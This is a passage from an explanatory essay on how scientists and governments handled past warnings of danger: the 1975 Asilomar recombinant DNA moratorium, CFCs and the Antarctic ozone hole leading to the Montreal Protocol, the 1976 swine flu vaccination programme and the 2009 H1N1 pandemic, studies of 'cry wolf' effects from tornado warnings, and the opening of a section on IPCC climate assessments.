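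Some of the reassuring evidence was available at Asilomar. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* grown in laboratories since the 1920s that rarely settles in the human bowel. Anderson and a colleague presented experiments indicating that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to examine the question thoroughly. Bernard Talbot of the NIH reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that they agreed K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

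Recombinant DNA research itself supplied another reason to worry less. It helped biologists discover that non-coding stretches interrupt many animal genes. An animal cell removes these stretches before it makes a protein, but a bacterium cannot, so a bacterium carrying an unmodified animal gene would often fail to make the protein. Scientists could hardly have learned this if they had extended the moratorium until they understood the risks.

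The NIH also paid for experiments to measure the risks, and Talbot says they helped make the case for relaxing the rules. Berg's group had asked for an experimental programme in July 1974, but the NIH did not publish a proposed plan for one until April 1979, four months after its first major relaxation of the rules. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm. Strict containment can't fully explain that record, because much of the work took place under looser rules. Talbot concluded that scientists had "initially overestimated" the hazards.

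Relaxing the rules took much longer than imposing the pause. Eighteen months passed between the Falmouth meeting and the revised guidelines of December 1978, which lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted some entirely. The NIH spent that time on drafts, hearings and a 136-page proposal, which received 170 comments. The new guidelines included a procedure for changing them, and the NIH then revised them about every three months.

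### Was the alarm needless?

The moratorium lasted a little over seven months and covered only certain experiments. The later containment rules probably delayed research more. Under Cambridge's additional rules, Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space at other institutions while they waited for a suitable laboratory, and Walter Gilbert took gene-cloning work to Porton Down, the British biological warfare research centre. Still, the rules did not stop the most valuable work. Researchers reported making a human hormone in bacteria in 1977 and human insulin by 1979.

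Critics could reasonably say that briefly consulting infectious disease specialists would have done as much good as a moratorium. Few of the scientists at Asilomar had experience with dangerous bacteria, and Anderson later called them "a bunch of innocents abroad". Specialists might have brought the Falmouth conclusions forward by a year or two. Watson made a more basic objection at the meeting. He said that nobody could measure the risks, and he wanted to drop the restrictions.

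However, nobody can show that a risk is small without measuring it. The possible harm was also unusual. Brenner warned before the meeting that in this field "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious" (quoted in Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). Even a small probability of such harm could justify delaying a few kinds of experiment for seven months.

The moratorium therefore looks prudent, but the rules that followed were stricter than necessary for perhaps two years. Fredrickson argues that the scientists' decisions in 1975 should not be judged by the absence of accidents since then. This is fair to them, though as a former NIH director he was also defending a system he had helped to build. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg did not want to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out.

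### What the scientists left off the agenda

The Asilomar meeting dealt with laboratory accidents. Cobb, a historian who attended the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025, points out that the participants did not discuss biological weapons. They apparently thought governments had dealt with them through the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later (Imperiale and Casadevall, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, 2025). The Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its Asilomar delegation were involved in it. A discussion among biologists probably could not have stopped the programme.

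The participants' silence about commerce was more awkward. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly moved to patent a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. Participants also gave little attention to organisms meant to live outdoors. Greenfieldboyce (2025), reporting for NPR on the anniversary, describes researchers who now imagine bacteria that would live in concrete and repair its cracks. Sealed laboratories could not contain bacteria used this way.

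Outsiders had asked for a say at the time. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent the meeting an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own. The participants did not formally discuss it. That evening a panel of lawyers warned them about liability and government regulation, which made them keener to reach their own agreement. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, considers this approach to self-regulation a more important legacy than the rules. AI researchers deliberately recalled the approach when they met at Asilomar in 2009.

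The public had a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research. Harvard announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper, but the notice did not mention recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper article in June 1976 and called hearings. He wanted to know why anyone would do such work in one of the country's most densely populated cities. The city council imposed a local moratorium, which lasted three months according to Scheffler and six according to Talbot. It also appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business.

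The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards, such as health monitoring for laboratory staff, and the council agreed. The residents had judged the danger much as the scientists had, which suggests that the Asilomar participants' technical judgement was sound enough. That does not excuse their leaving the neighbours out. People who lived near the laboratory had questions about sewers and ventilation that a list of containment levels did not cover. Sheldon Krimsky, a board member who later wrote a critical history of the controversy, conceded that a more open process at Asilomar might have lost control of the issues.

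Some scientists saw local rules as a threat. Singer (1977) warned of complications if every town made its own, and urged that the NIH guidelines cover private companies too. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate, so companies remained free to ignore the guidelines unless a state or city made them binding. But when the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives said "the battle" had already "been fought" in Cambridge, and that this was why the company preferred it to neighbouring towns with no rules.

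## The ozone layer: a treaty before the evidence was complete, 1974 to 1987

In the summer of 1974, as Berg's group was asking biologists to defer some of their own experiments, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would slowly destroy part of the ozone layer. Unlike the biologists, they were warning about a product that other people made and almost everyone used. Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, is spread thinly through the stratosphere, roughly 9 to 30 miles up, where it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops.

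### How one chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom off the molecule. Two reactions follow:

1. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
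2. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up and the chlorine goes free: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

Each cycle removes an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom that could have formed another. The chlorine atom is unchanged afterward and repeats the cycle until it is bound in a less reactive compound such as hydrogen chloride, and even then another reaction may release it. According to *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, a Resources article on the early controversy, each chlorine atom released destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules.

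Accounts differ on how much ozone loss Molina and Rowland first predicted. *Resources* gives 7% to 13%, while the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) gives 20% to 30%. But the newspaper article describes a later forecast of 4.9% to 9.4% as only slightly lower than Molina and Rowland's, which fits the 7% to 13% range better.

### The 1976 report and the spray-can ban

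The National Academy of Sciences reported on CFCs in September 1976 and largely supported the theory. Its committee expected that continued emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually remove between 2% and 20% of the ozone, most likely about 7%. Past emissions had probably removed 0.5% already. That loss was too small to detect, because ozone levels naturally vary by up to 5% either way.

The committee thought some regulation was "almost certain to be necessary" but saw little harm in waiting up to two years for better measurements. It calculated that halving emissions in 1979 instead of 1977 would add at most a sixth of a percentage point to the ozone loss at any later date. On those figures the advice was sensible, because halving emissions should eventually prevent about 3.5 percentage points of loss, and the delay would give up less than a twentieth of that benefit.

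Instead of waiting two years, US agencies began announcing plans to phase out CFC sprays within about a month, Resources reports. The ban took effect in October 1978, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. Regulation took two years even though officials started at once. If they had waited first, the ban might not have arrived until 1980.

The American ban on CFCs in aerosol sprays was easier to adopt because it cost little. Manufacturers could switch to hydrocarbons, which are cheaper but flammable, or to pumps, which spray less evenly, and bad publicity had already reduced American sales. Sprays such as deodorants and hair products accounted for more than half of the world's CFC emissions, and home refrigerators for less than 1%. The ban did not cover refrigerants, solvents or foams, and most European countries and Japan were more cautious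 about regulating.

### Why the estimate rose and then fell

The 1976 committee expected new measurements to reduce the uncertainty considerably. Instead, the academy's estimate more than doubled and then fell to less than half its original value.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 2% to 20%, best estimate about 7% |
| 1979 | 16.5%, half of it within 30 years |
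| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

The 1979 figure comes from Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, and the last two come from the NJIT timeline. Jacobs gives the 1976 estimate as 7.5% and mentions a British government report that doubted whether such calculations meant much when people understood so little.

The models included at least 192 chemical reactions and another 48 driven by light, and chemists were still measuring how fast many of them ran. In 1977 a laboratory found that one reaction, which produces a fragment called hydroxyl, ran far faster than modellers had assumed. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so the corrected models contained more active chlorine and predicted more ozone loss. Later measurements showed that other reactions used up hydroxyl faster than expected. More chlorine therefore stayed in hydrogen chloride, and the estimates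 of ozone loss fell.

The small totals also hid large changes at different heights. In one scenario by Donald Wuebbles, a modeller at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an overall loss of 2% combined a 30% loss in the upper stratosphere with a 10% gain lower down. Those numbers imply that about 30% of the ozone was in the upper region. If the gain lower down had been only 5%, the overall loss would have been 5.5%, nearly three times as large.

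Many people took the falling estimates to mean the danger was going away. By 1984 CFCs had become "a non-issue", as the Los Angeles Times put it. Rowland said the industry "jumped all over those low numbers", and Wuebbles thought the public had been lulled into "a false sense of security". But every later estimate lay within the range the academy had published in 1976, so none should have been much of a surprise. Even the lowest, a loss of 2% to 4%, was serious. The academy's 1982 report predicted 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States for each 1% of ozone lost, so a loss of that size meant 24,000 to 120,000 extra cases a year.

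Forecasts also depended on assumptions about future emissions. In 1986, NASA projected ozone losses assuming that emissions would stay at their 1980 rate. Wuebbles called this "silly" because production had grown by about 10% in each of the previous three years. In a 1985 report, the Environmental Protection Agency had assumed growth of 4.5% a year and predicted losses of up to 60% by the middle of the 21st century, though many scientists considered that too high.

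### The hole over Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey measured ozone at its Halley Bay station with a Dobson spectrophotometer. This instrument compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. The larger the difference, the more ozone lies overhead. A typical reading of 300 Dobson units means that the ozone overhead would form a layer 3 millimetres thick at sea-level pressure.

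In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in *Nature* that ozone over Halley Bay had fallen steeply in September and October, the Antarctic spring. By October 1984 the loss was about 40%. Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, had already told a conference about unusually low readings from another Antarctic station, but few people noticed.

No assessment had predicted anything like the Antarctic ozone hole. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that scientists expected the first damage about 40 kilometres up, where there is little ozone to lose, and expected the total amount overhead to fall by only about 1% a decade.

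The models lacked the chemistry of the polar winter. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over Antarctica, which becomes so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, hydrogen chloride reacts with another chlorine-storing compound to release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into atoms that destroy ozone and form chlorine monoxide. Loose oxygen atoms, which could free the chlorine from this molecule, are scarce at this height, but chlorine monoxide molecules can pair up, and sunlight then breaks the pairs apart and frees the chlorine again. The models had dealt with reactions between gases, so most of their chlorine remained in the compounds that store it.

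### What the academy's estimates left out

The academy was open about the limits of its knowledge. The 1976 committee listed unknown chemical reactions among its reasons for doubt. In 1982 the National Research Council, the academies' operating arm, published *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction*. In the preface, the committè chairmen promised to explain "what we know now, what we do not know" and how soon the gaps might close. The committees also worked reasonably quickly, starting in May 1981 and finishing in March 1982, after the Environmental Protection Agency gave them three extra months to consider an international workshop.

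However, varying the speeds of known reactions cannot reveal the effect of an unknown one. The range of 2% to 4% described the models' results, but many readers took it as a limit on what could happen in the atmosphere. The academy can hardly be blamed for missing the cloud chemistry, but it should have put the warning that its models might be incomplete next to the figure people would remember. It underestimated the problem, as critics of climate assessments say such bodies usually do.

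A global average was also a poor way to detect a hole. The 2026 hole covered about 25 million square kilometres, or 5% of the Earth's surface. A 40% loss over that area for two months would lower the world's average ozone for the year by only about 0.3%. An estimate of the global average could therefore have been nearly right without showing the loss over Antarctica each spring.

### The readings NASA flagged

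NASA says its computers did not reject the low satellite readings of ozone. According to a popular story, they did, and NASA could otherwise have discovered the ozone hole first. *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, says scientists instructed the computer to ignore anything outside the expected range.

Richard McPeters, who headed the agency's ozone processing team, described what happened in a letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990). The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong but kept them. The check was reasonable because nobody had reliably measured ozone that low before 1983. In July 1984 the team processed the data from October 1983 and saw a sudden increase in flagged readings. They compared the readings with those from the South Pole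 station, which reported 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180.

The satellite's low readings were correct, but NASA's team spent months checking its instrument because it didn't know that the South Pole observers had used the wrong wavelengths. In late 1984, the team submitted a summary of the readings for a conference, some months before the British paper appeared. McPeters traced the myth to a colleague who had not been directly involved in the processing and gave a wrong answer on television.

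This defence comes from the people the story blames, but the conference summary supports it. The story still has some basis, because old expectations did make the hole harder to measure. Bhartia and McPeters explain that the software interpreted readings using 21 standard ozone profiles, none of them below 200 units. It could not reliably handle much lower values until the team added new profiles.

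NASA and the British also missed a chance to compare their readings. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia asking whether satellites could confirm readings of around 200 units at Halley Bay. Staff there forwarded the letter to a colleague, but no record shows that it reached the satellite team in Maryland, which had not yet processed that season's data. The Halley Bay figures were also missing from the archive that the team later used for its checks. If the team had known about them in the summer of 1984, it could probably have trusted its own readings months sooner.

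### From Vienna to Montreal

Governments had begun negotiating before they knew about the hole. In March 1985, two months before the *Nature* paper, 43 countries met in Vienna. The United States wanted an immediate ban on CFCs in aerosols. The Vienna Convention set no limits on CFCs, but its members agreed to do more research, disclose their production and meet again in 1987.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists still disagreed about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and some suspected changes in the winds or the solar cycle. Research aircraft were flying into the hole that month. Their measurements showed that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide rose, which was strong evidence that CFCs were the cause. NASA published its atlas of satellite data from the campaign,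 *The 1987 Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment* (Krueger, Ardanuy and colleagues, 1988), the following March.

Bhartia and McPeters think the ozone hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing of the treaty, though it made the treaty easier for politicians and the public to accept. The negotiations started from the model forecasts, but *The New York Times* had published a satellite image of the hole in November 1985, and it is hard to believe the negotiators ignored it.

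Relatively few companies made CFCs, which made it easier to win industry's support. According to a 1989 assessment published online by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, fifteen producers from around the world jointly paid for a study of whether the alternatives were safe. Aerosol makers already had substitutes in 1987, but refrigerator makers needed more time, and a gradual schedule allowed for that.

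The treaty also let governments act before the science was settled. It required them to review the limits at least every four years based on new assessments, and they could tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. If the danger had turned out to be small, they could have stopped at the first, modest cuts.

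### Recovery so far

Every country has now ratified the protocol. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept their policies in place. The executive summary of the next assessment has been published, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

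Recovery may take longer than the 2022 dates suggest. According to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), space debris and emissions from ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

The weather also makes progress hard to judge from any one year. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The United Nations' Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex and notes that ozone concentrations inside it stayed above those of the worst years in the early 2000s.

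## Influenza in 1976 and 2009: alarms that proved too large

The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol could start with modest cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals and tighten them as evidence arrived, but in March 1976, American health officials worried about a new influenza virus believed they had two weeks to decide whether to vaccinate the whole country. Manufacturers grow influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the coming season's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters. The officials chose to vaccinate everyone, but the pandemic they feared never came.

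The next administration's health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out what had happened. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they reconstructed the decision from files and interviews with most of the people involved.

### One death at Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training base in New Jersey, came down with respiratory illnesses. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the influenza on the base was the Victoria strain, which was already circulating widely. But on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus from four of the men, including the one who died, as swine influenza.

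Experts believed that a virus of this kind had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 20 million people worldwide, including 500,000 in the United States, many of them young adults. Since the late 1920s it had apparently circulated only in pigs, so few people under 50 would have antibodies against it. Both of its surface proteins also differed from those of the strains then infecting people. Specialists call such a change an antigenic shift, and they assumed that a pandemic followed almost automatically.

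Many of them also thought a pandemic was nearly due. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza researcher, had just argued in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, citing 1946, 1957 and 1968. Three dates are weak evidence of a cycle, and a historical review that Neustadt and Fineberg cite found gaps of 10 to 49 years between definite pandemics.

By early March investigators knew of 13 men who had fallen ill with swine flu, and antibody tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it. The virus could clearly pass between people, but searches in the surrounding towns, at other Army camps and abroad found no further spread. One death in about a dozen cases troubled the CDC's advisers. If 500 men had been infected, the death rate was only 0.2%, but a single death was too few to estimate either rate reliably.

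### How a possibility became a prediction

The CDC's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts, met on 10 March. None of its members thought the chance of a pandemic was negligible. Neustadt and Fineberg later learned that most privately put it between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a figure at the meeting because these were personal judgements, not scientific findings. Nobody could promise that the virus would be mild. For the first time, scientists had spotted a new strain early enough to make vaccine for everyone before the next winter. Reuel Stallones, dean of a school of public health, summed up the mood: "if we believe in preventive medicine we have no choice."

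Russell Alexander, another member, asked what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of using it. David Sencer, the CDC's director, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question. His staff had already rejected a stockpile because vaccination takes two weeks to protect someone, and they argued that in that time influenza could spread through a city while air travellers carried it to others.

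The stated risk then grew as the warning moved up through the government. Sencer's memorandum of 13 March described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and presented the choice as "go or no go". Two days later David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Five days before that letter, the estimated odds had been at least four to one against a pandemic.

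Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, blame Mathews's department for invoking the 1918 pandemic, which they say the CDC had deliberately underemphasised. J. Donald Millar had run the programme under Sencer, so both men were defending their own work. Their account fits poorly with the memorandum, which listed the 1918 death toll second among its facts.

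President Gerald Ford was fighting for his party's nomination, and his aides warned him that no choice could help him politically. One remembered thinking that Sencer's memorandum was "a gun to our head", because it would leak if Ford rejected it. Ford asked to hear from scientists before deciding. On 24 March he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines. Alexander was not invited. Ford asked for a show of hands, and everyone supported the programme. He asked for objections and heard none, then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone with private doubts. One of the experts later regretted keeping quiet.

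That afternoon Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

### The programme and its end

Trials soon showed that one dose did not protect children adequately. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers against most injury claims, and the manufacturers would not release vaccine until the federal government took on the risk. In August, after a mysterious disease killed veterans who had attended a convention in Philadelphia, Congress passed the necessary law in a week, even though laboratory tests had by then ruled out influenza.

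Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after receiving injections at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Millar then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die each day, so if a million people of that age were vaccinated, more than 100 would die within a day by coincidence. The CDC could have told the states and the press this before vaccination began.

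In November a Minnesota doctor reported a patient who had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal form of paralysis, after vaccination. More reports followed, and the CDC surveyed neurologists in eleven states. The risk appeared to be about eleven times higher in vaccinated people, with roughly one case per 105,000 vaccinations and one death per 2 million. For the 40 million civilians vaccinated, those rates imply about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

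Sencer and Millar point out that the benefits of vaccination would have far outweighed this risk if swine flu had been spreading. But by December only one more case without a clear link to pigs had appeared, in Missouri. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination.

The direct cost was $137 million, which Sencer and Millar put at less than $500 million in 2006 dollars. Califano replaced Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health who had championed the programme. News of Sencer's removal got out while he was presenting evidence at a public meeting on influenza vaccine. A television network's science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists considered "above suspicion", and that they no longer saw it that way.

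### What the official review criticised

Neustadt and Fineberg thought Ford wanted to protect the public and had received a badly framed choice. They rejected the popular theory that he had acted for electoral gain.

The review's closing chapter, *Reflections*, traces much of the trouble to the experts' refusal to state a probability. Cooper and Sencer were proud of refusing, because they considered such figures unscientific and likely to mislead the public. But months without a new case should have lowered the estimated risk, and Ford had no estimate to revise, so a danger described as "possible, probability unknown" in March could still be described that way in July. The advisers could have given him an estimate. According to a note in the National Academies Press edition of the review, some of them gave their figures anonymously to an academic study a few weeks after the meeting.

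Sencer had also combined two decisions that had different deadlines. Manufacturers needed to order eggs within two weeks, but nobody had to decide in March whether to inject the vaccine in October. The officials could have bought the vaccine and planned to use it only if a set condition was met, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

The programme also had no set dates for reconsidering it, a step that Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office later recommended. *Reflections* adds that setting dates achieves little unless officials have written down their assumptions and said which evidence would change their minds.

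The case for immediate vaccination was defensible, and Kilbourne still defended it decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Sceptical state officials claimed they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a second outbreak. That was probably too optimistic, since the actual programme had six months to prepare and still took eleven weeks to reach 40 million people, though a visible epidemic would surely have made everyone move faster. Sencer and Millar still think it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, but they concede that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate".

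### Why making the vaccine could still be right

Cooper did once offer odds of "one to 99", or a 1% chance. Suppose that was the chance of a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* puts American deaths in 1918 at 546,000, and the population had roughly doubled since then, so a comparable pandemic would have killed about a million people. If having vaccine ready would prevent a quarter of those deaths, the expected number of lives saved is:

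0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.25 = 2,500

Sencer's memorandum estimated that the vaccine would cost $100 million, or $40,000 for each life the government could expect to save. That seems worth paying, even with a 99 percent chance that no 1918-scale pandemic would occur.

The answer depends heavily on the probability. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some advisers may have had in mind a 2% chance of a pandemic and a 2% chance that it would be severe. Multiplying these gives 0.04%, which lowers the expected saving to 100 lives and raises the cost to $1 million per life. The case for buying the vaccine would then rest mainly on milder pandemics, which were more likely and still costly. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976), who collected the experts' anonymous estimates, calculated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion. They used a probability of 10%, which makes the expected loss $600 million,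 so the vaccine would pay for itself if it prevented a sixth of the damage.

Deciding whether to inject the vaccine requires a separate calculation. Vaccinating 200 million people would cause about 100 deaths from Guillain–Barré syndrome, a risk nobody could have quantified in March. Suppose that waiting for a second outbreak would halve the number of lives the vaccine saves, losing 125,000 in a 1918-scale pandemic. Vaccinating at once then saves lives on balance if the chance of such a pandemic is above 100/125,000, or 0.08%. This threshold works like the one for warning, and Cooper's 1% is well above it. Counting the nonfatal cases of paralysis and the damage to the CDC's reputation would raise the threshold, perhaps considerably.

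On these assumptions, even a plan to vaccinate everyone was defensible in March. The plan became much harder to defend as months passed without swine flu, and officials had no way to tell when the chance of an epidemic had fallen too low to justify it.

Public reluctance weakened the economic case as well. Schoenbaum and colleagues concluded that vaccinating only people aged 25 and over would be worthwhile if more than 59% of them accepted. Their paper appeared on 30 September, the day before vaccination began. A Gallup poll had already found that only 53% of Americans intended to take part, and fewer than a third of adults eventually did.

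### The pandemic of 2009

Another new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in April 2009, and this one did spread around the world. WHO declared its first "public health emergency of international concern", the formal alert it also issued for Covid-19 in 2020. On 11 June 2009 it declared a pandemic. The term described how widely the virus had spread, not how deadly it was, so the declaration was accurate even though the disease turned out to be mild for most people.

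A year later the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of legislators from across the continent, accused WHO of exaggerating the pandemic. It acted on a report by the British politician Paul Flynn, *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010). The Assembly (2010) claimed "overwhelming evidence that the seriousness of the pandemic was vastly overrated" and said governments had wasted large sums. It also found "grave shortcomings" in transparency, which raised concern that drug companies had influenced the decisions. Flynn told the session that the industry had made large profits from the pandemic declaration, according to Medindia's *Council of Europe Reviews WHO Flu Handling Strategy*. The resolution passed by 60 votes to 1, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010).

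WHO's own review was already under way, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had analysed the 1976 programme. His committee interviewed vaccine company executives, Flynn, and the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, which had also criticised WHO. It concluded that WHO had performed well in many ways but with some shortcomings, and found "no evidence of malfeasance" (Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*). It also judged the world ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. "We were lucky this time," Fineberg wrote in the preface to WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011).

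The review was not fully independent of the organisation it judged. WHO's director-general had proposed it, and John Mackenzie, who chaired the emergency committee that advised her during the pandemic, was a member of the review committee until he had to resign. The review also did not assess whether the response was worth its cost, so it did not answer the Assembly's complaint about wasted money. Its finding on malfeasance is reassuring about corruption, but secrecy about advisers' interests can damage trust even without corruption.

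### Counting the dead

By August 2010 WHO had received reports of 18,449 laboratory-confirmed deaths, far fewer than the tolls given for earlier pandemics. Most people who die of influenza are never tested for it, and historians and epidemiologists estimate the earlier tolls from deaths above the normal level. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* warned in response to WHO's critics that the two kinds of figure are not comparable.

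Simonsen and colleagues used statistical models in *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* to estimate that the virus caused between 123,000 and 203,000 respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009, roughly ten times the confirmed count. The gap was smaller where testing was better. *Estimating Influenza Deaths in Canada, 1992–2009*, for example, compares 428 confirmed deaths with a modelled total of 740.

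A Dutch study, *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality*, applied the same method to the pandemic and to ordinary influenza seasons:

| Netherlands | 2009 pandemic | Average season |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 612 | 1,956 |
| Deaths at ages 0–4 | 77 | 16 |
| Years of life lost | 15,845 | 17,908 |

The pandemic killed fewer than a third as many people as an average season, but its victims were much younger. Each lost about 26 years of life, compared with 9 in an ordinary season, so the total years lost were nearly the same. The estimates are uncertain, with pandemic deaths ranging from 266 to 958. They still suggest that the Assembly was right that the pandemic was far milder than feared, but also that the confirmed deaths made it look milder than it was.

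### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Officials often worry that after a false alarm the public will ignore the next warning. Much of the evidence on whether this happens comes from tornado warnings in the United States, because about 75% of them are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties across parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. They found that a rate one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The comparison controlled for other influences on casualties, but areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

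In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. They found that residents' beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rates in their counties, and that the actual rates did not predict whether people took shelter. This weakens the case that false alarms have a strong effect but does not rule one out, because surveys, unlike casualty records, depend on people's reports of their own behaviour.

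University of Washington researchers ran a controlled experiment on how false alarms affect compliance. Participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost, with advice from a computer. False alarms made up 29 of 45 recommendations to salt (64%) in one group and 38 of 56 (68%) in another. The second group trusted the advice less and followed it less often, though the effect was moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). People also complied more and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of frost.

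These studies concern frequent warnings about familiar dangers, and people can learn over many storms how much to trust them. A national panel may raise an alarm only once in a generation. One conspicuous mistake could shape its reputation for years, or most people could have forgotten it by the next alarm. The tornado figures don't establish which is more likely, but they show that a warning service can be wrong three times out of four and still persuade many people to take shelter.

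## Climate assessments: do they understate the danger?

Tornado forecasters find out within hours whether a warning was right, but climate scientists may have to wait thirty years. In the meantime, sceptics call them alarmists, while others, including some prominent climate scientists, think official assessments tend to understate the danger. If they are right, governments that plan around the published figures should expect most surprises to be bad ones.

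### How the IPCC settles its wording

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a full assessment every five to eight years. Governments approve an outline, and teams of scientists then write the chapters from published research. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second (IPCC, 2024). Governments then comment once more on the final draft of the summary for policymakers. In the latest assessment, reviewers sent 78,007 comments on the physical science volume alone, and the authors had to answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing. They could cite a paper only if a journal had accepted it at least one to three months before they finished the final draft, a rule that keeps out unchecked claims but also the newest evidence.

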